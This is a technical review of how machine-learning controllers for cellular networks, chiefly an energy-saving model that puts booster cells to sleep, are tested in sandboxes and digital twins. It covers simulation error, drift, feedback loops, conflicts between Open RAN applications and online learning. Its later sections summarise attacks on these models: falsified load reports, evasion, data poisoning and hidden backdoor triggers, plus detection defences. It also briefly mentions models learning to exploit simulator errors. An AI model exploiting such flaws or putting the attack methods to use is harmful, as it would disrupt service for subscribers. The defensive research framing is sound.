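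*CausalSim* (Alomar, 2022) identified a general problem with replaying recordings, which is that the choices of the algorithm in use affect what gets recorded. For example, small chunks often finish before a connection reaches full speed, so an algorithm that favours them makes connections look slow. CausalSim estimates the underlying conditions and simulates how they would have affected a different choice. It can do this because Puffer assigned viewers to algorithms at random, so every algorithm should have faced the same mix of conditions. The correction cut simulation error by 53 percent relative to an expert-designed simulator and by 61 percent relative to a conventionally trained one. It also changed the conclusions about which algorithms were good, and a live deployment supported the new ones.

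Load recordings from a cellular network have the same defect, because the old rule's decisions about boosters affected the load on every neighbouring cell.

Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, worked instead on coverage of rare conditions. Slow connections cause most stalls, but over two months in 2021, fewer than 6.5 percent of Puffer's recordings had an average speed below the bitrate of the highest-quality video. Training a controller on randomly chosen recordings therefore includes few slow connections. Plume sorts the recordings into groups and replays important but rare groups more often. They used it to train a new controller, Gelato, in simulation, then ran Gelato on Puffer for more than a year. Gelato stalled 78 percent less than Fugu and 75 percent less than a controller developed with CausalSim, with better picture quality.

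Gelato is strong evidence that a simulator can produce a controller that works on real networks. It is weaker evidence that a good simulator score can be trusted, because Pensieve also scored well in simulation and it took the live trial to tell the two apart.

Such trials need a great deal of data when failures are rare. Only 4 percent of Puffer's streams stalled. Even with at least two and a half years of video for each algorithm, the 95 percent confidence intervals on time stalled extended between 13 and 21 percent either side of the average. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a controller that Facebook trained in a simulator and put into production. According to Yan and colleagues, even 30 million streams there did not show a statistically significant change in stalling.

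Cellular operators would find a trial like Puffer harder to run. A streaming service can give neighbours different algorithms, and a poor choice interrupts one person's programme. A model that puts a booster cell to sleep affects every phone in the area and the load on the surrounding cells.

### An accurate twin can prefer the wrong policy

Operators often use a sandbox to choose between policies, the rules or models that turn measurements into actions. Lu and colleagues warn that a twin can look accurate on individual channel or traffic statistics and still mislead an operator about which policy is better.

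A less accurate digital twin can lead an operator to a better choice. In a made-up example, policy A puts two booster cells to sleep and policy B puts one to sleep. On the real network, A would raise the coverage cell's load to 102 percent of its capacity and B would raise it to 85 percent. A twin that underestimates load by 5 percentage points predicts 97 and 80 percent. Neither prediction exceeds capacity, so the operator picks A, which saves more energy but would overload the real cell. A twin that overestimates load by 10 percentage points predicts 112 and 95 percent, so the operator correctly picks B.

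Errors can also add up over a sequence of decisions. Reinforcement learning usually scores a policy by summing its rewards over time, with the reward at each successive step discounted by another factor of γ. If a twin's reward is off by at most ε at each step and everything else in the twin is accurate, its total score for a policy can be off by as much as ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for γ = 0.99. The twin could then rank two policies in the wrong order unless their scores differ by more than 200ε.

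These errors may not cancel out, because a model can learn to exploit them during training, as in the example of the simulated stadium crowds. Lu and colleagues cite such exploitation as one reason small modelling errors can have large effects.

One proposed direction for research is to evaluate a digital twin by how closely the effects of policies in it match their effects in the real network. The operator would check whether the twin ranks actions and candidate policies in the same order as the real network, whether it predicts the same limit violations, and whether policies lead it into the same states about as often. The paper that proposes this does not report a trial of it.

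*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) similarly argues that digital twins in general should count as accurate if they correctly predict how the real system responds to an intervention. A twin can predict well how the system evolves on its own, yet fail to predict what would happen if someone switched off a booster.

*Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (2025) proposes a measure of a digital twin's fidelity that gives an upper limit on how much reward a policy trained in the twin would lose on the real network compared with the best possible policy. The paper argues that the usual measures of accuracy are not directly connected to the controller's objective. An upper limit on lost reward would be more useful to an operator than a percentage of accuracy, but it is only as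 reliable as the information about how the real network responds to actions, which the operator usually lacks.

An operator can start by checking the twin's predictions against network records of how much load the neighbours took on whenever the old rule put a booster to sleep. Most of those records will come from quiet nights, because that is when the old rule acted. The twin's predictions would remain untested for busier hours, when a new model might save more energy.

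### Narrowing the gap

Ruah and colleagues review three ways to make models trained with twins more reliable. One is to calibrate the twin. The operator sets up a few test transmitters and receivers and records the radio channel between them. Software then adjusts the material properties of walls and other surfaces in the twin until the simulated channel matches the measurements. This works badly if the twin has a wall in the wrong place, because changing the materials can't correct the timing of the reflected waves. Their method therefore alternates between estimating a timing error for each path and adjusting the materials.

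One calibration test used a street canyon with the direct path blocked, so the signal arrived by two reflections, one from each wall. The digital twin had one wall out of place, which introduced timing errors. Calibration that ignored these errors predicted the received power poorly at every bandwidth tested. A method that treated the timing as random improved once the bandwidth was nearly wide enough to tell the two paths apart. Estimating the timing errors greatly reduced the error in predicted power, even at lower bandwidths.

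Calibration needs a large data set from the site itself. It corrects only what the operator measures, so modelling wall materials more accurately will not make simulated crowds more realistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends comparing the extremes as well as the averages of real and simulated data on traffic load, delay, bursts of lost packets, signal quality, users' movements and link failures. Lu and colleagues add that a calibrated simulator can become less valid when conditions move outside the calibration data. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (Liu, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats calibration as a recurring cycle, in which prediction errors and new measurements lead to a revised twin that must pass validation before use. OpenTwin, for example, updates its estimates from live measurements.

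Another approach is to account for uncertainty about the environment. In Ruah and colleagues' Bayesian method, the operator keeps many versions of the twin, weights each by how plausible it is given the measurements, and trains the model across all of them. They tested this in a simulation where four devices share a channel to one base station. Packets are less likely to arrive when several devices transmit at once, but the twin's developers do not know by how much. Devices trained on a range of possible values performed better than those trained on only the most probable one, especially when data were scarce.

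An operator could use the same idea in testing by running a finished model in every plausible version of the twin and looking at the worst results. This takes more computation. A bigger weakness is that the versions may share a mistake. If all of them wrongly assume that the coverage cell's signal gets through a certain metal roof, running the model in a thousand versions will not reveal the error.

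Domain randomisation is a similar but cruder method. Developers vary the simulated traffic, movements, interference and delays over chosen ranges, without necessarily fitting them to measurements. A model trained this way is less likely to depend on one simulator's quirks. Lu and colleagues report that the choice of training scenarios affects performance in unfamiliar conditions, and that excessively harsh or broad variation makes training less efficient and its results more erratic. Varying the conditions also does not show how often each occurs on the live network, so it can reveal that a model fails in sudden crowds but cannot replace the 2 percent figure in the calculation above.

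The remaining method, prediction-powered inference, accepts that the twin is wrong and uses a small amount of real data to estimate by how much. In training, it corrects the loss, the measure of error that the model learns to reduce:

corrected loss = loss on twin data + (loss on real examples − loss on the twin's versions of those examples)

The same arithmetic works for an ordinary average. For example, a twin might predict an average load of 60 percent over 10,000 hours. The operator has measurements for 200 of those hours, and they average 63 percent, while the twin's predictions for the same hours average 58 percent. Adding the 5-point difference to the twin's overall average gives a corrected average of 65 percent. According to Ruah and colleagues, the method can work well even if only 1 to 10 percent of the training data are real.

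The evaluation used models that choose the direction in which a base station aims its signal, given a phone's location. Training on the digital twin's data as if it were real had no clear benefit over training only on the few real examples. The basic correction helped somewhat. A refined version did much better by splitting the real data into parts and rotating their roles, so that every example helped both to calibrate the twin and to estimate its remaining error.

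In another test, set in a city with one base station, the twin was badly wrong for phones with no direct line of sight to the antenna. For these phones, the model with the basic correction did worse than one trained on real data alone. A single correction is right only if the twin is equally wrong everywhere. Suppose a twin is exact for 90 percent of phones and 30 points too low for the rest, so its average error is 3 points. Adding 3 points to every prediction makes the exact ones 3 points too high and leaves the others 27 points too low. In the test, separate corrections for phones with and without line of sight reduced the error across the whole area.

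Someone still has to know which distinction matters. Line of sight is an obvious one for radio engineers, but the twin's errors might also depend on the weather or on the software version of a neighbouring base station. In this test, the data that stood in for reality also came from ray tracing, and the four-device system was simulated too. The evaluations are therefore good evidence that the methods can correct one simulation to match another, but they provide less evidence about real networks.

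Using data from the live network avoids this doubt, and Fugu does so cautiously. Its neural network only predicts how long a chunk will take to arrive, which the server can check seconds later, and a conventional planner makes the decisions. A cell-sleep function could likewise learn to forecast load from live measurements while a fixed rule controls the boosters. This would improve the forecasts without risk to subscribers. As in shadow mode, however, the operator would not see the results of decisions that the fixed rule never makes.

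A live trial in 100 cells would expose common failures quickly. With sudden crowds in 2 percent of hours, the model in the earlier calculation would fail about 14 times on the first day. Ruling out more than one failure a day across 10,000 cells would again take 720,000 cell-hours without a failure. A live trial can't run faster than real time, so this would take 300 days. The network might change in that time, though live data sometimes stay useful for that long. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day and found no benefit over versions trained up to 11 months earlier, although they suspected the older versions would eventually become outdated.

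## Failures that arise only in live operation

A sandbox test covers one version of a model and one state of the network. After deployment, traffic and equipment change, the model's own actions alter its inputs, other applications adjust the same cells, and some models keep learning. A cell-sleep model that correctly passed the test can therefore fail months later. A better sandbox would catch some of these failures, depending on the cause.

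### Drift

Drift is a change in the network or its traffic after which a model no longer fits. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) lists changing user behaviour, new applications, varying traffic and subtle shifts in radio conditions as possible causes in wireless networks. *McUDI* (2024), a paper on models that predict failures in IT systems, adds hardware and software upgrades. For example, an update might change how base stations calculate load, so that a cell reports 35 percent instead of 40 percent for the same traffic. The cell-sleep model would then put boosters to sleep too early.

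*Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) distinguishes virtual drift from real drift. In virtual drift, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct output for each input stays the same. For example, a new housing estate might make a previously rare load of 70 percent at 8 p.m. common. In real drift, the correct output for a given input changes. If a cinema adds a late showing, a load of 20 percent at 10 p.m. that used to halve by 11 p.m. might now triple. Real drift is worse for the cell-sleep model because the inputs still look ordinary, and the model puts the booster to sleep just before the audience leaves.

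Models decay at very different rates. In the Puffer trial, versions of Fugu up to 11 months old did as well as one retrained every day. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) found that a model predicting which of a mobile operator's customers will leave became outdated much sooner. The researchers tested it on three six-month periods, each starting a month after the one before, and measured precision, the share of flagged customers who really left, and recall, the share of leavers it flagged. The model stayed useful for up to five months, after which the score combining these two measures fell below the target. Precision had already dropped sharply in the second period, while recall hardly changed. Two standard checks of the input data for shifted distributions and missing values did not explain the drop.

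That model does not control a network, so the five-month figure is not an estimate for a cell-sleep model. The more useful finding is that a model can get worse for reasons that cannot be identified from its inputs.

*ADORN* (2026) tested traffic forecasting under drift in an Open RAN setting, where a reinforcement-learning agent decided when to retrain the forecasters. The agent at first retrained them about four to six times per episode, then settled at one to three, which kept the forecasting error at 17 to 18 percent. A simpler policy that always retrained did so eight times per episode and forecast more accurately. Retraining helps, but each time it produces a model that has not been tested in the sandbox.

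Operators can easily overlook drift. *From Simulation to Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of network performance models, warns that many small changes are harder to notice than one large one. For example, suppose a cell-sleep model that relies mainly on the time of day has learned that the coverage cell can take a booster's phones at 11 p.m., for a total load of 75 percent. If traffic grows by 2 percent a month, that total rises by less than 2 percentage points each month but passes 100 percent after 15 months.

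*Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) points out that drift can also affect only some cells or travel corridors while the network as a whole looks stable. If the forecasting error rises from 5 to 15 percentage points in 50 cells around a new stadium, the average error across 10,000 cells rises only from 5 to 5.05 points.

A better sandbox would help with changes that the operator can foresee. The operator can add a planned site to the simulation or install a software update in a test network first. It can also raise the simulated traffic in steps until the model fails, which would show how much growth the model can tolerate. But nobody can simulate every future change. Some, like the late film, would be easy to simulate, but only if the operator knew about them beforehand. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* calls it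 unrealistic in many cases to include every possible scenario in the training data, and the same surely applies to test scenarios.

Regularly retesting the model in a digital twin would catch more failures, provided that the twin has kept up with the network. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) simulated a twin that had fallen out of date. An energy-saving xApp and a coverage xApp requested different transmit powers for the same cell, and the twin predicted which compromise would work best. The researchers made the twin drift by 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power. A method that stopped relying on the twin once its predictions became inaccurate cut the gap to the best possible choice from 11.19 to 0.55 on their scale. An operator that retested a cell-sleep model in such a twin could approve it based on network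 conditions that no longer hold.

### Feedback from the model's own actions

A cell-sleep model changes the load it predicts. For example, a coverage cell might be at 50 percent load and two boosters, A and B, at 15 and 25 percent. All three have the same capacity, and demand stays flat all night. The model keeps A asleep as long as it forecasts a load below 70 percent on the coverage cell, and it forecasts by extending the trend of the past hour.

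1. At 10 p.m., the model expects the coverage cell to have room for A's phones and puts A to sleep.
2. Most of A's phones move to the coverage cell and a few move to B. The coverage cell's load rises to 62 percent and B's to 28 percent.
3. At 11 p.m., the model treats both increases as growing demand. It forecasts 74 percent for the coverage cell and 31 percent for B.
4. Because 74 percent is over the limit, the model wakes A. The phones return, and the coverage cell drops back to 50 percent. The higher forecast for B also gives the model less reason to put B to sleep.
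5. At midnight, the model sees a fall from 62 to 50 percent and forecasts 38 percent. It puts A to sleep again, and the cycle repeats.

A real forecaster would be more sophisticated, but it could make the same mistake if it were trained only on nights when A was awake. Its training data would contain no example of the coverage cell's load jumping because a booster went to sleep.

*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* measured this kind of feedback on its testbed, where an xApp divides a cell's capacity among network slices. When the xApp raised a slice's share by 5 percentage points, the slice's measured usage rose by an average of 7.0 percent in the next control cycle. When the xApp cut the share by 8.25 points, usage fell by 6.4 percent. Usage barely changed when the share stayed the same. The xApp's next reading therefore depended partly on its last decision.

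The designers had anticipated one failure, in which a slice repeatedly loses and regains part of its share. A slice with a 33 percent share that uses 15 percent of the cell is 45 percent utilised. The xApp takes back a quarter of the share of any slice below 50 percent utilisation, which leaves this one with 24.75 percent. If the xApp then compared usage with the reduced share, the slice would appear 61 percent utilised, get its old share back, and lose it again in the next cycle. The xApp avoids this by always comparing usage with the original share.

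Even with this precaution and with load averaged over three cycles, the researchers logged 11 episodes in 17 minutes in which a slice's share changed at least four times within a set window. No other program was setting those shares. Some of the changes may have been appropriate responses to bursty traffic.

Feedback can also work slowly, through retraining. While a booster sleeps, it records zero load. If someone retrains the model on those records without marking the sleeping hours, the model predicts no demand for the booster at night and puts it to sleep more often, which adds more zeros to the next data set. The neighbours' records include the traffic displaced from the booster, but they understate demand if crowding slows that traffic down.

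A better sandbox would catch much of this. The oscillation between 10 p.m. and midnight would appear on the first simulated night if the simulated phones moved when A went to sleep. To find the slower problem, the operator would have to simulate months of operation, including the retraining. People's reactions are the hardest effects to simulate. Subscribers who get slow connections every evening might switch to Wi-Fi or to another operator, which would lower the measured demand and make the model more likely to keep the booster asleep.

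### Conflicts between applications

An operator can run a cell-sleep rApp alongside other vendors' applications that adjust handovers, transmit power or the division of capacity. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes the O-RAN Alliance's three classes of conflict between applications. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect each other or the same performance measure, and the operator can observe the connection. An implicit conflict is like an indirect one, except that the operator cannot observe the connection.

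Two actions that are safe separately can be dangerous together if they conflict indirectly. Suppose a street at the edge of a booster's area receives the coverage cell's signal with 2 decibels to spare. The cell-sleep rApp can then safely put the booster to sleep. While the booster is awake and serving the street, a separate power-saving xApp can safely turn the coverage cell down by 3 decibels. If both act on the same night, the signal falls 1 decibel short and the street loses service. Each application would have passed a sandbox test on its own, even a perfectly realistic one.

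Applications can also keep undoing each other's changes. *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when mobility, load-balancing and energy-saving functions act independently. The resulting oscillation adds signalling traffic and degrades service. Controllers that learn make the problem worse, because as each adapts to the others, it changes the conditions they have learned to handle.

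#### Predicting conflicts from separate tests

PACIFISTA is a framework for predicting conflicts before deployment. It works in four stages:

1. **Profiling.** The operator runs each application in a sandbox under various conditions, such as different numbers of phones and traffic patterns. The framework records how often the application chooses each setting and how the network performs.
2. **Detection.** A graph links applications to the parameters they control, and parameters to the measurements they affect. If two applications lead to the same point in the graph, they may conflict.
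3. **Evaluation.** The framework compares the two applications' profiles under the same conditions. The further apart their distributions are, the higher the severity score, which runs from 0 to 1.
4. **Mitigation.** The framework admits applications in order of priority. It rejects any whose conflict with an application already admitted exceeds the operator's tolerance.

The researchers tested it on Colosseum, a large radio emulator, with one base station and six phones in an emulated part of Rome. Pairing a baseline xApp with the most similar one reduced throughput on the slice for high-speed data by 16 percent, with a severity score of 0.21. Pairing it with the least similar one reduced throughput by 32 percent, with a score of 0.59. A tolerance of 0.25 would therefore admit the first pair and block the second. In a separate demonstration, an energy-saving xApp and a throughput xApp running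 together delivered about half the throughput of the throughput xApp alone. They also used more capacity than the energy-saving xApp alone, so neither achieved its goal.

These results are good evidence that the score can rank conflicts, but weaker evidence about trained models from competing vendors, because the xApps with the large conflicts drew their settings at random around fixed averages. The three trained xApps shared a goal and conflicted little. PACIFISTA also normally profiles each application separately, so a profile may not show how the application behaves once another changes its inputs.

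The framework's severity score does not predict how the network will perform. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, added such a prediction for applications that set the same parameter. The latest command determines the setting, so an application that sends commands more often should have more influence. If application *i* sends a command every τᵢ seconds, its weight is

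wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/τⱼ)

and the predicted distribution is the weighted average of the separate profiles. An energy-saving xApp that acts every 2 seconds would get a weight of 83 percent against a throughput xApp that acts every 10 seconds.

The researchers checked this with three combinations of timing, measuring the largest vertical gap between the predicted and actual cumulative distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely separate. The gap was at most 0.17 for throughput. For allocated capacity it was 0.45 in one case, partly because the energy-saving xApp guarantees enough capacity to meet requests and so rarely reached the low allocations in the forecast. According to the paper, accuracy may fall when applications respond strongly to each other. A cell-sleep rApp and a traffic-steering xApp could well do this, because each changes the load that the other reads.

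#### How many combinations there are to test

With *A* applications, there are *A*(*A* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ᴬ − *A* − 1 groups of two or more.

| Applications | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

Timing and network conditions multiply these numbers. Testing all 45 pairs of ten applications with 16 timing combinations under 20 network conditions takes 14,400 runs, or 100 days at ten minutes per run. Profiling the ten applications separately under the same 20 network conditions takes only 200 runs, or about 33 hours, which is the main attraction of PACIFISTA's approach.

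Testing applications in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* deliberately created such a conflict by running three copies of an xApp, each of which guaranteed 40 percent of a cell's capacity to one phone. Any two guarantees fit into the cell, but all three need 120 percent. In 17 minutes, the detector logged 49 of these three-way conflicts, plus 147 in which a phone's guarantee exceeded its slice's share. The detector ignored repeats of the same conflict for 20 seconds, so the counts depend more on that interval than on how often ordinary applications would conflict.

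Some conflicts between xApps are not worth resolving. In *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) simulated four xApps and a system that weighs the cost of each intervention. The system intervened in 19.8 percent of conflict episodes, deferred action in 66.8 percent and tolerated the rest. Its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of always intervening. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) reports simulations with 30 percent fewer interventions and better network performance than under a fixed-priority rule.

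Some evidence comes from real equipment. According to Brach del Prever and colleagues, Sultana and colleagues showed in 2025 that conflict management can improve performance on a testbed with commercial devices, but only for direct conflicts. Almohammedi and colleagues cite a multi-vendor demonstration in which an energy-saving rApp and a traffic-steering xApp needed careful coordination to avoid degrading users' experience.

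Under TS 28.105, a consumer can request joint testing of a group of models, but ETSI intends this for models that a training function has produced to work together. The test runs them on a data set, not in a network that their actions could change. The requirements for emulation refer to a single model or inference function. An operator that wanted to test independent vendors' applications together would need something closer to ITU-T's sandbox, which can run several pipelines at once.

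Such a sandbox could reveal the coverage hole in the street if the operator ran both applications in it, used an accurate radio map, and tested a night when both acted. The operator needs to test only the combination it plans to run, not a million of them. But if it runs 20 applications and each is updated once a month, it will have 240 new combinations a year.

### Models that keep learning

ETSI divides a reinforcement-learning agent into a training component, which updates the model, and an inference component, which uses the model to choose actions. In offline mode, a separate function collects network states, actions and rewards, and the training component learns from them later.

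In online mode, the training component learns from the results of each action while the inference component continues to act. A new model may go from training to use without any external trigger, and may skip separate testing and emulation. TS 28.105 does not yet support this mode, although one of its requirements is that the management system should be able to report it as a type of learning.

The standard allows training on the live network. This seems compatible with offline mode if the agent acts there with a fixed model while another function records the results. Training then produces a new version, which the operator can test before replacing the old one.

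If a model keeps training after deployment, its sandbox result soon goes out of date. A cell-sleep model might estimate the value of putting a booster cell to sleep at 5.1 and the value of keeping it awake at 5.0. An update that lowers the first estimate by 0.2 reverses the decision, possibly in every cell where the two estimates are close. Training on new conditions can also make the model worse at handling earlier ones. After weeks of training on quiet summer nights, it may handle December crowds worse than the version that passed the test.

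If each nightly update has a 0.1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 31 percent. To retest every version, the operator would have to run the 300 simulated days from the earlier calculation every night.

Exploration, in which the agent tries actions that it currently rates as worse, is a risk even if every update improves the model. If the agent makes one decision an hour for each of 10,000 boosters and explores in 1 percent of those decisions, it would take 2,400 exploratory actions a day. If crowds occur in 2 percent of hours, as in the earlier example, and the model would normally keep boosters awake for them, the agent would put about 48 boosters to sleep in crowded hours every day. The agent would be exploring as designed, so these actions would not be software errors.

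According to ETSI, the main drawback of reinforcement learning is that it could harm the network. TS 28.105 therefore provides for limits on which settings the agent may explore and which parts of the network its actions may affect, as well as fallback actions if the agent behaves unexpectedly. For instance, an operator could protect evening users by allowing exploration only between 2 and 4 a.m., but the agent would then learn nothing about evening conditions.

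A sandbox cannot test a version of the model that does not exist yet, but it can test the learning process. An operator could let the agent learn in many simulated networks, some with sudden crowds or faulty load reports, and count how often it learns a harmful policy. The operator could also test the limits on exploration by simulating the worst sequence of actions they allow. If the agent may switch off a booster only when the coverage cell reaches the booster's whole area and is less than half full, the operator can simulate every permitted combination of sleeping boosters in a small district. The result would still hold after the model's next update, as long as radio coverage and traffic had not changed.

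## Attacks on inference functions in service

Sudden crowds, software updates and conflicts between applications cause harm only when they happen to trigger a weakness in the model. An attacker can look for the weakness and exploit it at the worst possible time. An operator can reasonably accept a cell-sleep model that fails by chance in one simulated hour out of a million, but an attacker who can reproduce the conditions of that hour can make the model fail every evening.

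### Who could mislead a model

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) examines who could carry out such an attack in an open RAN, where applications from different companies share a controller. One possible attacker is a malicious xApp or rApp that the operator itself installed. O-RAN's security rules require each application to identify itself with a certificate, and the controller checks the package for tampering during installation. Neither measure helps if the package contained malicious code before the vendor signed it.

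A malicious application can mislead another application's model only if it has permission to change the measurements that the model reads. Operators can restrict permissions by role, but they may carelessly grant write access to an application that only needs to read. Other applications need write access to do their job. For example, a malicious rApp that collects and cleans load data for other applications could make a busy booster cell look idle to the cell-sleep model without any unauthorized access.

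An outsider could reach the same measurements through a data store that still has its default password. A base station can also falsify its own reports. In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) point out that several companies may now run parts of one network, and a company paid by the number of phones it serves has a motive to cheat. They connected a network simulator to the O-RAN Software Community's controller and had one cell misreport its measurements to the traffic-steering function. The cell received almost 3.5 times as many phones as it would have with honest reports.

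Attackers using phones or jammers need the least access, since they only have to be within radio range. Aizikovich and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on a traffic-steering model, in which altered phone measurements reduced coverage rates by up to 50 percent and jamming by up to 25 percent.

| Attacker | Access needed | Possible effect on the cell-sleep model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious xApp or rApp | Installation, plus permission to change shared measurements | A busy booster looks idle |
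| Intruder in the data store | A password or a software flaw | Many cells' reports change together |
| Dishonest base station | Control of that station | Its own cells' reports are false |
| Manipulated phones | Ordinary subscriptions | Signal measurements are wrong, or extra traffic keeps boosters awake |
| Supplier of the model | The model or its training data before delivery | The model contains a hidden fault |

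A phone could not easily make a busy booster look idle, because the base station measures the load itself. An operator worried mainly about coverage holes can therefore concentrate on the base stations, the data store and the other applications.

### Altered inputs, poisoned data and hidden triggers

*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how O-RAN systems use data, distinguishes evasion from poisoning. In evasion, the attacker alters the inputs of a model in service. The model does not change, so its decisions recover once the inputs are no longer altered. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, so the model learns something false and keeps making mistakes even on unaltered inputs. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* that a poisoned model may stay in service for a long time without raising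 suspicion.

If the operator retrains on live data, one attack can affect both the model in service and its next version. For example, false load reports would mislead the current cell-sleep model, and a later version trained on those reports would learn that the booster has no evening traffic.

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor in a model, which then works normally until a particular pattern in its inputs triggers a harmful action. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) describe this as a supply-chain risk in *ORAN-DEFEND*. Training a good controller is expensive, so operators may buy finished models they can't inspect or retrain.

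A sandbox is poorly suited to finding hidden triggers. Suppose the trigger is a combination of measurements that occurs by chance in one in 100 million cell-hours. The earlier test of 720,000 cell-hours would have less than a 1 percent chance of including it. If the model passed, the operator's bound on accidental failures would be right, but the attacker could still set off the trigger in every cell they can reach.

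Ordinary poisoning is easier to catch, as long as the sandbox doesn't use the same poisoned data. For example, a model that has learned to ignore evening traffic would overload the coverage cell on the first simulated evening.

### Experiments on an xApp and a power-saving rApp

Gajjar and colleagues tested evasion attacks on two functions. The attacker could observe each model's inputs and outputs and alter the inputs, but had no access to its internals.

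The xApp decides whether a jammer is interfering with phones' transmissions. The researchers ran two versions of it on a 4G/5G testbed with real radio signals, one that reads images of the radio spectrum and one that reads KPMs. The rApp resembles the cell-sleep model in the earlier examples. It reads the load on a coverage cell, two booster cells and their neighbours, and outputs which boosters to switch on or off. The researchers used 40 days of load data from a real city to train and attack it, then measured the effect on service in a commercial network emulator.

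The results below are for alterations prepared in advance and reused on every input. The xApp figures are for the version that reads spectrum images. Alteration sizes use the researchers' scale, on which the largest alteration was ten times the smallest.

| Result under attack | Size 0.05 | Size 0.2 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xApp: correct decisions | 99% | 89% | 37% |
| rApp: wrong decisions of any kind | 7% | 35% | 90% |
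| rApp: the particular wrong decision the attacker wanted | 1% | 11% | 69% |

When the xApp missed the interference, the base station kept using a fixed data encoding instead of adapting to the poor signal. More data blocks arrived with errors, and throughput fell. In the emulator, the attack on the rApp switched off two of six boosters at a busy time. The phones they served moved to the coverage cell, which could not carry the extra load, and throughput dropped suddenly.

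The smallest alterations had little effect on either function. If the rApp reads load on a scale from 0 to 1, as is common, an alteration of 0.5 could change a report by up to 50 percentage points, which a simple check might detect. An alteration of 0.2 would be harder to detect and still led to a wrong decision about a third of the time.

The xApp's speed also gave it some protection. The better-performing methods took between 1.4 and 4 seconds to tailor an alteration to each input, too slow for a control loop of at most one second, so most inputs went through unaltered. Alterations prepared in advance avoided this delay. An rApp that decides every few minutes would give an attacker time to use either kind of alteration.

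These experiments show what an attacker could do with access to the measurements, but not how often an attacker would gain that access.

### What robustness tests in a sandbox can find

An operator can include known attacks in its sandbox tests and measure how much a report has to change before the model makes a harmful decision. Suppose the cell-sleep model switches a booster off when it forecasts a load below 70 percent on the coverage cell. With accurate reports, it forecasts 74 percent at 10 p.m. and 95 percent at 7 p.m. If an error in the reports changes the forecast by the same amount, the attacker has to hide just over 4 percentage points of load at 10 p.m. and just over 25 points at 7 p.m. A runtime check that catches errors above 10 points would catch the attack at 7 p.m., the busy hour, but miss the one at 10 p.m., which would do little harm.

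Neural networks are less predictable because small changes to several inputs can add up. The operator would have to test many combinations, and an attacker might still find an untested one.

Developers can also use known attacks to make a model more robust. Adversarial training adds altered examples, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. Distillation trains a second model to reproduce the first model's output probabilities, which smooths the decision boundaries. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) tested distillation against a malicious xApp on a radio testbed. According to Losada and colleagues, the defended model's accuracy was above 90 percent.

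In the 2025 experiments, the attacks overcame both distillation and adversarial training. Distillation forced the attacker to increase the average size of an alteration by only 0.05 on the researchers' measure. Adversarial training forced an increase of 0.16, and the attack succeeded once the average reached 0.35. The developers had used examples made by the same method as the attack for adversarial training, so this defence might protect an operator less against an attacker who uses a different method.

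Adversarial training is still useful because attackers then need larger alterations, which are easier to detect. But a sandbox test covers only the attacks the tester knows about at the time. Attackers can study the deployed model and its defences for months, perhaps on their own copy of a commercial xApp, and need only one method that works. Adding that method to the sandbox tests afterwards would help protect the next version.

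### Authentication, access control and consistency checks

Authentication lets the controller verify which base station sent a report and that no intruder on the link between them changed it. It does not stop a dishonest base station from signing a false report with its own valid certificate.

Access control limits what each installed application can change. For the cell-sleep model, the operator could allow only the function that collects load reports to write them, and give every other application read access at most. Gajjar and colleagues recommend regular audits of these permissions and continuous monitoring of how installed applications behave. Most controllers lack such monitoring, according to their paper.

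Unlike these two measures, a consistency check indirectly tests whether a report is true, by comparing it with earlier reports and with reports from elsewhere. If a booster's load falls from 40 to 5 percent within a minute and no neighbouring cell gains any phones, either many people stopped using their phones at once or the report is wrong.

Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector called MARRS that learns such relationships from honest data. For each cell, a neural network compresses recent measurements into a short summary and then reconstructs them from it. A second neural network does the same but also uses summaries from all the other cells. Reports that don't fit the cell's usual behaviour or the state of the cellular network are hard to reconstruct, so MARRS flags a report when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. It classified 99.2 percent of reports correctly in the simulated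 network with the dishonest cell.

An attacker who controls one cell can't easily make neighbouring cells' reports agree with a false one, but an intruder in the central data store can, because they can change every report. The operator would then need a measurement that the intruder can't alter, such as a count of active phones taken directly from the core network.

### Cleaning the inputs

Input sanitisation changes suspicious measurements before they reach the model. RADAR, which Yared Abera Ergu and Van-Linh Nguyen published in 2025, combines it with retraining and distillation to protect an xApp that allocates radio resources. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* that RADAR is meant to maintain service quality during an attack. Its main limitation, in their view, is that it protects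 only one xApp and leaves the others on the controller exposed.

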